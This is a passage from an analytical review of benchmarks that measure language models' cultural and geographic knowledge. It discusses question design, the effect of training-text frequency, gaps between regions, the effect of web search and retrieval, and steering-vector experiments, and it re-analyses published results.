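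When models had to judge each option separately, they averaged 49.6% on questions with one correct answer and 20.9% on those with several. The difference was 45.5 percentage points for o1 and 6.1 for people. Chiu and colleagues conclude that models tend to choose the most typical answer and reject other valid ones.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) provides some separate evidence for such a tendency. It asks 105 models to choose one answer where many would do equally well. "Oak" makes up 95% of all answers to one such request, and models that don't choose ketchup as a condiment nearly always choose mustard. Giving the most typical answer is fine when only one is wanted, but the same habit could make a model reject the spoon.

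However, a general reluctance to call anything true would have almost the same effect. A model that rejects every wrong option but accepts each right one only half the time would score 50% on questions with one right answer and 25% on those with two, where it has to accept both. These scores are close to the actual averages, and the model doesn't need to prefer typical answers to get them. Publishing separate rejection rates for typical and less typical right options would show which explanation is better.

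Questions about customs may have several right answers more often than questions about geography do. A country usually has one capital, while the right greeting can depend on age, sex and occasion. In CulturalBench's question on how young Yoruba people greet their elders, the right option combines two customs, prostration for men and kneeling for women. If these were separate options, the question would have two right answers.

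There seems to be no published count of such questions by topic, although the CulturalBench data are public. The closest figures are for BLEnD, where food questions have the most accepted answers but family questions have only about as many as education questions. This suggests that food questions have unusually many right answers, but not that questions about customs in general do.

An uneven share of questions with several answers would probably have only a modest effect on a topic's score. These questions make up 8% of CulturalBench, and models score 29 points lower on them on average. If their share were 20 percentage points higher among customs than among other topics, the customs score would be about 6 points lower. A 10-point gap would require a 35-percentage-point difference in share.

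### Options that give the answer away

Chiu and colleagues scored 40.4% by choosing the option closest to the country's name. A model that knew a fifth of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same.

The shortcut of choosing the answer associated with the named country probably works better for some topics than for others. Chopsticks are associated with China and a kurta with South Asia, so the country's name helps with questions about food and clothing. "Arriving 15-30 minutes late" is less closely associated with Peru. Multiple-choice questions could therefore overstate models' knowledge of food and clothing relative to punctuality. Testing the shortcut separately on each of the 17 topics would be an easy way to check this.

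### Removing the questions that models get right

Researchers often make benchmarks harder by removing or rewriting easy questions. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most thorough procedures for doing this. The benchmark has 2,610 items in 14 languages, covering 16 topics such as food, travel, heritage and social life. Each item is a realistic situation followed by a question.

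Lin and colleagues first gave every draft question to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen-Max. If no more than one model answered a draft correctly, it went straight to the final checks. Annotators tried to make the other drafts harder by replacing a well-known thing with an obscure one, changing the context, or combining two facts in one question. After testing eight models in 15 settings, the researchers also dropped every question that was answered correctly in all 15. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search did best on the remaining questions, answering 44.5% correctly.

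This is a sensible way to build a test that doesn't become obsolete at once, but it can hide real differences between facets or even reverse them. Suppose researchers write 100 questions on each facet, and some are so easy that every model gets them right:

| Invented example | Easy questions | Other questions | Score on the others | Score before removal | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
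| Customs | 20 | 80 | 30% | 44% | 30% |
| Geography, first case | 60 | 40 | 30% | 72% | 30% |
| Geography, second case | 60 | 40 | 20% | 68% | 20% |

In the first case, models do much better on geography than on customs, but removing the easy questions makes the two facets look equally hard. In the second case, geography has some very obscure questions along with the easy ones, so it looks harder than customs once the easy ones are removed. Both filtered scores are correct for the questions that remain, but they don't show how much models know about either facet as a whole.

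Rewriting can have a similar effect. Lin and colleagues give the example of replacing Hong Kong with the MacLehose Trail, one of its less familiar hiking routes. This is an easy way to make a geography question harder, because there are many obscure places to choose from. A more obscure version of a rule about table manners is harder to find, so annotators may have to add context or a second fact instead. The rewritten questions would then differ in form as well as difficulty.

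Screening could help explain why scores on the different facets of *MSQA*, which also used it, are so close together. CulturalBench contributors could make a question harder by adding a negation, for instance, which also changes its form. The question on Moroccan grandparents is about which gesture is *not* a common way to show them respect. If researchers published the number of questions in each facet before and after screening, along with the models' scores on the full set, readers could compare facets and most of the benefits of screening would remain.

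### Whether a custom has one right answer

Many anthropologists would object to an answer key for customs. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examine 20 benchmarks and argue that most treat culture as a list of fixed facts or opinions, whereas anthropologists see it as something people adapt to the situation and argue about. They identify six common flaws: taking material or contributors from unrepresentative online platforms, equating cultures with countries, treating a few annotators as representative of a whole group, reducing moral judgement to survey scales, assuming that people agree, and leaving out context.

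These flaws could contribute to the gaps between facets because they should affect customs questions more than geography questions. Whether a gift is suitable may depend on how well the guest knows the couple, while the area of a province doesn't depend on who is asking. A model that gives a reasonable answer for one situation can be marked wrong because the question writer had another in mind. Part of any low customs score would then be measurement error.

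AlKhamissi and colleagues don't test how much the flaws change scores, and some of their verdicts are debatable. They fault NormAd but not CulturalBench for assuming agreement, even though Chiu and colleagues also use majority votes to decide which CulturalBench answers are right. They credit BLEnD with attention to differences within countries, but still list equating cultures with countries among its flaws.

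Benchmark designers have anticipated several of these objections. Chiu and colleagues let local people choose several answers, say that they didn't know, or mark a question as unanswerable. When most UK respondents couldn't answer a question about Wales, the researchers sent it to people living in Wales. They acknowledge that five people are a small sample and that countries are too coarse a unit. Elsetohy and colleagues told their writers to avoid both stereotypes and obscure trivia, and to skip templates that don't suit their country. They recommend using Macaron to find specific weaknesses and advise against using it to rank cultures.

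These measures make the answer keys more reliable, partly by leaving out customs that people disagree about. Chiu and colleagues started with more than 3,000 questions and had 1,696 left after checking for agreement. Uzor and colleagues also changed or dropped questions on which native speakers couldn't agree. A high score on the remaining questions shows that a model knows widely shared customs, but not that it can deal with contested ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues would record the disagreements as part of the data, which would be more faithful to how people live but harder to score.

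Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, propose nearly the opposite remedy. They object to general questions, such as what young people in Spain usually drink at night clubs, because the answers vary and invite stereotypes. Their guidelines call for factual questions with one short answer that anybody who grew up in the country would know but that ChatGPT and similar models would ideally get wrong. The resulting Portuguese benchmark, Tuguesice-PT, has 327 questions. The examples mostly concern facts such as the first king, the year of the republican revolution and the number of World Cups won. This approach avoids the problem of several right answers but probably leaves out most social customs.

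Their questions also avoid naming Portugal, since people rarely name their own country when they talk to a chatbot. Branco and colleagues tested seven models with and without an instruction to assume a Portuguese context, and gave them 232 BLEnD questions adapted to Portugal for comparison:

| Model | Tuguesice-PT, no instruction | Tuguesice-PT, with instruction | BLEnD questions, with instruction |
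|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8% | 77.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama 70B | 25.7% | 63.3% | 51.3% |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8% | 60.9% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 24B | 15.6% | 57.2% | 47.0% |
| Llama 8B | 9.8% | 40.4% | 44.0% |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.3% | 38.5% | 42.7% |
| Sabiá 7B | 8.0% | 27.8% | 31.0% |

One added instruction raised Gemini's score by 42 points. Without it, the models may have been answering about Brazil or no country in particular. The instruction made almost no difference to Gemini on the BLEnD questions, which already name Portugal. A score on questions that leave out the country therefore combines two abilities, guessing where the user is from and knowing the answer. (Translating CulturALL's questions into English lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8 points, perhaps for the same reason, since the original language is a clue to the country.)

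Branco and colleagues point out that Gervásio 70B, a version of Llama with extra Portuguese training, beats the original by 14 points on Tuguesice-PT but by less than 2 on the BLEnD questions. They take this as evidence that their benchmark is better at identifying models that suit a culture. With the instruction, however, Gervásio's lead disappears. Its extra training seems to have made it more likely to answer as if a question were about Portugal, without giving it more knowledge of the country.

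The last two columns can also be used to compare facts about a country with everyday habits in it, which Branco and colleagues don't do. Both sets of questions are in Portuguese, require short answers and use the same scoring. The four largest models did better on the facts, by 23 points in Gemini's case, with a margin of error of about 8. The three smallest did slightly better on the habits. Gemini's lead on facts is striking because the question writers tried to choose facts that chatbots get wrong, and it is some of the best evidence that large models know documented facts better than daily life. But a reply earns credit only if it contains the accepted wording, which is a much stricter test when the question is what people drink at night clubs than when it is the year of a revolution.

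## How much has been written down, and whether web search helps

Gemini does better on Portuguese facts than on Portuguese habits, which fits the idea that models know geography better than customs because people have written more about geography. Many documents repeat facts about places in much the same words and in many languages, while people mostly learn customs by living with them.

If this is right, models should do better on things that appear more often in their training text, and geography should become hard where people have written little about a place. Web search should also help more with facts than with customs, because a search engine can't find what nobody has written. (Search can't add much to facts that a model already knows, either. The largest gains should be on long-tail facts, which are in some documents but not many.)

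### Frequency in training text

It is well established that models recall facts about named people and things better when those facts appear more often in text. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) points out that recall dropped sharply for subjects less popular online on both PopQA, a 2022 benchmark, and the later Head-to-Tail. Work by Chang and colleagues (2024) suggests that this happens because models periodically forget facts during training and keep only those that come up again soon enough.

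That last finding is cited by Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, who made one of the few measurements of frequency that separate facets of culture. They used OLMo-7B, a small open model whose training text anyone can search. The model completed sentences about what a neighbour from a given culture probably eats for dinner or is wearing, 300 times per topic for each of 110 cultures. Li and colleagues then looked up every dish and garment in the training text and calculated

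contribution score = documents linking the item to the culture / all documents mentioning the item

A document counts as linking an item to a culture if it mentions them close enough together and isn't mainly about other cultures. If one culture's score is far higher than the others, the item counts as memorised for that culture, as biryani does for India.

| | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Different items the model named | 2,370 | 1,002 |
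| Cultures with at least one memorised item | 97 of 110 | 45 of 110 |
| Memorised items per culture, on average | 11 | 2 |
| Rank correlation between a culture's memorised items and the documents mentioning it | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Share of answers that were generic, such as rice or jeans | 79% | 91% |

Cultures that appear in more documents have more memorised items, as the explanation predicts. But part of this correlation is built into the method, because an item counts as memorised only if enough documents link it to the culture, which is unlikely when the culture appears in few documents. The study also doesn't score answers as right or wrong, so it shows what the model associates with a culture, not how accurate the model is.

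The difference between food and clothing is harder to interpret. People may write more about national dishes than about national dress, but Li and colleagues don't compare the amount of text on the two topics. There may also be fewer distinctive garments to learn, since people in most countries wear jeans and shirts.

How often a word appears in the training text seems to affect which answer a model gives as well as what it has learned. Almost all the generic clothing words appear at least 1,000 times as often as the memorised ones. A model may have learned what an ao dai is and still describe a Vietnamese neighbour as wearing a T-shirt.

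More text doesn't always help. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, gave models a short text and had them pick out the place, dish or other item it mentions. They tested this in Arabic and English with items from Arab and Western culture, and used a large collection of web pages to estimate how often each item appears. Models did best on Arab items that appear roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times. They did worse on the rarest ones and, especially in Arabic, on those that appear more than a million times.

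Many of the very frequent items are ordinary Arabic words with a second meaning. One place name is also the word for "proposed", and the dish makloube shares its name with the adjective "flipped". Counting such a word greatly overstates how much people have written about the place or the dish. The problem appears to affect places more than food. These are scores for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Item to pick out | Arabic text, Arab item | Arabic text, Western item | English text, Arab item | English text, Western item |
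|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Food | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |
| Drinks | 82.7% | 78.2% | 99.1% | 97.7% |
| Religious sites | 82.5% | 83.0% | 98.5% | 97.7% |

In Arabic, Llama is 15 points worse at recognising Arab places than Western ones, but there is almost no difference for food. The answer is always in the text, so this tests reading rather than recall. But a model that fails to recognise a village's name in a sentence probably didn't learn much from the sentences about that village in its training data.

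Customs are plausibly rarer than geography in training text, but no study seems to have counted them. Dishes and towns have names that software can search for. Customs are harder to count because people can describe one, such as arriving half an hour late, in many different ways.

### Geography where less has been written

High scores on geography may partly reflect which places the questions are about. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) had 200 people label 2,850 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of English exam questions on 57 subjects. Of these questions, 28% require cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge, and about two thirds of that group require geographic knowledge. Among the labels that link a question to a region, 64.5% are for North America and 20.4% for Europe, which leaves about 15% for the rest of the world.

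Suppose a model gets 80% of such questions right for North America and Europe and only 40% for everywhere else. Its overall score would be

0.849 × 80% + 0.151 × 40% = 74%

Knowing half as much about most of the world would cost it only 6 points. (Singh and colleagues use "geographic" broadly. The knowledge can be about a region's politics, for example, as well as about where things are.)

Studies that compare regions mostly find that models score lower on poorer ones. According to *BRoverbs* (2025), WorldBench, a 2024 benchmark built on World Bank statistics, found notably higher error rates for low-income countries, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) reports worse results for Cairo, Kabul and Sucre in Bolivia than for major cities, especially New York. *ListQA* (2026), whose questions require lists of facts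 from Wikipedia, finds that models do worst on Africa and Asia. All the models in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) were better at checking statements from the global North than those from the global South.

Some of these comparisons use different questions for different regions, so the African questions might be harder for other reasons. Afolabi and colleagues avoid this by using the same 100 questions for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. The questions are about population and health statistics, such as the total fertility rate, and the answers mostly come from official sources. Native speakers wrote the questions in four languages of Nigeria and translated them into English. These are the averages for eight models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6:

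| Language of the question | United States | United Kingdom | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Yoruba | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

The best model got no more than 31% of the Nigerian questions right in any language. An official statistic can appear in only a few documents, even though it has most of the qualities that are supposed to make geography easy. It is checkable, stated in a standard form and available in English.

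Afolabi and colleagues also tested their best model on all 54 African countries, in English. It scored 96% on culture, 98% on politics and 26% on statistics. Documented facts about a country can therefore be much harder for a model than questions about its culture. The scores don't show that African customs are easy for models, because the culture and politics sets are smaller and their questions may be about better-known things.

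Numerical questions are a large part of the difficulty, even for a country as well documented as the United States. Afolabi and colleagues cite LocalBench, in which models correctly answered 56.8% of narrative questions about American counties but less than 15.5% of numerical ones.

Afolabi and colleagues reject online prominence as the cause of Nigeria's low score because the United States and the United Kingdom score similarly, even though the United States is far more prominent online. This conclusion is too strong, because a model may need to see a figure only a certain number of times to learn it. American and British statistics could both appear that often online while Nigerian ones do not.

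The 30-point gap may also exaggerate the difference in knowledge. One survey report supplies 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers, so a model that learned little from that report will miss most of them. The American answers probably depend less on one document, since the largest group from one source that Afolabi and colleagues mention has 26 answers. Some health indicators are close to 0% or 100% in rich countries, which makes them easier to guess.

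Some evidence counts against a simple ranking of regions. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), the open model Velvet-14B scored 66% on 341 questions about Africa and 59% on 4,288 about Europe, a difference too large to be chance. When Tanwar and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on where World Heritage sites are, it averaged 80% for India, 78% for the United States and only 57% for Germany, although Germany is well documented.

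The choice of questions could explain the trivia result. A quiz question about a distant continent is likely to be about something famous there, while quizzes about Europe may go into more detail. In *CARTE*, Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues (2026) avoided existing quiz questions because these mostly cover widely known facts that models have already learned. They used Gemini 3 Flash to write questions about the regions of France from documents in institutional archives. For about 30% of the 3,132 questions in the final set, fewer than two in five of the 32 open models tested answered correctly.

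These models were small, with at most 30 billion parameters. But France is a rich country with a widely used language, and every answer came from a published document. Geography seems to be easy for models when the facts are famous, and every country also has obscure facts.

### Web search and a knowledge base

Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, tested whether outside information helps models with everyday facts and norms. For facts, they used about 34,000 English multiple-choice questions from BLEnD, covering ten countries. For norms, they used about 2,600 stories from NormAd in two versions, one that gives the country and one that also gives the value behind the norm.

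The researchers compared three ways of answering. In the plain version, the model got only the question. In the search version, Google's software turned the question into a web search and gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the relevant text it found. In the knowledge-base version, the model got up to five passages from a collection built from four existing cultural datasets. In some runs, the model first discarded passages it classified as irrelevant. Search was available only for Gemini, but the researchers also tested the knowledge base with GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 7B.

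Web search raised Gemini's score on Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%, while the best knowledge-base setting reached only 62.9%. One of the Ethiopian questions is about the country's most popular sports team. Gemini chose Real Madrid without help, but with search it chose the correct option, "coffee", which refers to the Ethiopian Coffee club.

Search helped with norms too. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues chart the overall scores without printing them, but the gains can be estimated from their *t*-tests. Let *m* be the gain in the share of correct answers, *n* the number of questions, and *q* the share of questions on which search turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. For a paired *t*-test on right and wrong answers,

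*m* = √(*q* × *t*²/(*n* + *t*²))

The value of *q* isn't published, so the table gives the gain for two plausible values:

| Test | Questions | *t* | Gain if *q* is 10% | Gain if *q* is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD | 34,000 | 6.49 | 1.1 points | 1.9 points |
| NormAd, country only | 2,600 | 7.46 | 4.6 points | 7.9 points |
| NormAd, country and value | 2,600 | 3.69 | 2.3 points | 4.0 points |

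Search therefore seems to have helped about four times as much with norms as with everyday facts, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The gains would be equal only if the share of results that search changed were 17 times as large on BLEnD as on NormAd. Even if search had changed every result on BLEnD, the gain there would have been only 3.5 points.

The large improvement for Ethiopia is thus unusual. If a tenth of the BLEnD questions were about Ethiopia, it alone would add 1.4 points to the overall score, possibly most of the total gain. Search apparently helped little across the other nine countries combined, perhaps because Gemini could already answer most of what a web search could answer about places such as the United States and the United Kingdom.

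The knowledge base shows a similar pattern. Across the three models, its best setting was significantly better than the plain version on both versions of NormAd, but not on BLEnD. It often failed because a retrieved passage was about the right country but the wrong situation, or the reverse. Its coverage was also uneven. About a quarter of the entries in one of its sources were about the United States.

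Norms probably gained more from search in this experiment because they were better documented than the everyday facts. NormAd takes its norms from the Cultural Atlas, so a search engine may find a page that states the rule in plain English. BLEnD's answers come from surveys of local people, and there may be no web page about what most Ethiopians do on a given occasion. The result is consistent with search helping with whatever people have written down, but it doesn't show how well search works for the many customs that no guide describes.

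Web search helped less when the prompt included the value, which fits this account because the value already supplies part of what a search would find. Web search also raised scores a little in *MSQA*, whose answers all have documented sources.

Search clearly hurt performance in another test. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used about 4,600 questions in which the model has to name the nationality of a person described only as, say, "exciting". The correct response is to say that it isn't sure. With search, Gemini picked the stereotyped nationality much more often. The published *t*-value of 63 implies that its score fell by more than 40 points. The researchers suggest that web pages reinforce stereotypes. A system built to find answers may also be less likely to say that a question has none.

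Outside information did not significantly improve Gemini's stories either. Ninety people, nine from each of the ten countries, rated how culturally informed its stories about their country were, on a scale from 0 to 4. The prompts covered topics such as eating fruit or arriving at a dinner party. Ratings did not differ significantly between stories written with search, with a knowledge base, or with neither. Search sometimes led Gemini to summarise what a story might contain instead of telling one, which lowered its ratings. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues distinguish between knowing facts about a culture and writing like somebody who has lived in it, and conclude that retrieval mainly helps with the facts.

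All three models are small and old by current standards. A stronger model might gain less from search because it already knows more, or it might make better use of what it finds.

### Answers that models know but don't give

A knowledge-base version also got the question about the Ethiopian Coffee club right, although none of the retrieved passages mentioned the club. In one setting, the only passage was about Ethiopian sport in general. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues think it may have steered the model away from answers from other countries.

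*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* gives a simple example of the same effect. GPT-4o describes a pumpkin as orange when the question is in Japanese, but as green, which is right for Japanese pumpkins, when the question mentions Japan. The study measures this effect with two-option questions in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Some prompts include a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", while in others the language is the only clue to the user's country.

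It also tests whether researchers can bring out the local answer without mentioning the country, by changing the model's internal state. They run the model on prompts with and without the country and subtract the average states:

*v* = average state with the country − average state without it

They then add a multiple of *v*, called a steering vector, to the state while the model answers a prompt that doesn't name the country. The table gives the share of local answers, with the best of three such vectors for each set of questions:

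| Questions | Language only | Country stated | With steering | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6% | 100% | 79.7% | 65% |
| First names | 60.7% | 90.9% | 74.8% | 47% |
| Food, traditions and laws | 55.7% | 78.6% | 63.5% | 34% |
| CulturalBench | 75.2% | 86.0% | 78.4% | 30% |

The questions about cities and names mainly test whether a model takes the language as a clue to where the user lives, so much of the gap on them has little to do with hidden knowledge. A typical question is whether the user more likely lives in Chicago or Istanbul, which has no definite answer until the user mentions a country. GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions when the prompt gave no country.

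Steering is better evidence that the model already has the knowledge. One of the vectors comes only from questions about first names, yet it raised the score on food, traditions and laws from 55.7% to 63.5%. A vector made from names contains no facts about food, so those facts must already have been in the model. The researchers found a similar improvement when they repeated part of the test with options from several cultures. This suggests that the vector does more than push the model away from American answers, which could have raised the score on the many questions that pair a local option with an American one.

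On CulturalBench, however, the names vector added only 1.7 points. CulturalBench's questions are the closest of the four sets to ordinary customs, and their wrong options don't have to be American. The evidence for hidden knowledge is therefore weakest on the questions most relevant to explaining low scores on customs. Stating the country still raised the score by 11 points, so that cue was enough to recover some of the missing answers.

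Even a hint as weak as one local word before the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, greatly reduced the gap in all the models. They may need the hint because of how often different answers appear in the training text. If American answers are far more common there, a model may give one even when it has learned the local answer, just as OLMo-7B defaults to T-shirts.

This can't explain the low scores on Nigerian statistics, because every question in NaijaFacts names the country. Afolabi and colleagues looked for another kind of hidden knowledge by asking questions in the Nigerian languages but requesting answers in English, which changed average scores by less than 2 points in every language. Putting the whole question in English raises the average from 11% to 20%, so the models must know some facts that they miss in the Nigerian languages, although the paper concludes that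 a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yoruba doesn't know it. Even in English, the models miss four out of five of the Nigerian statistics, and they probably never learned most of those.
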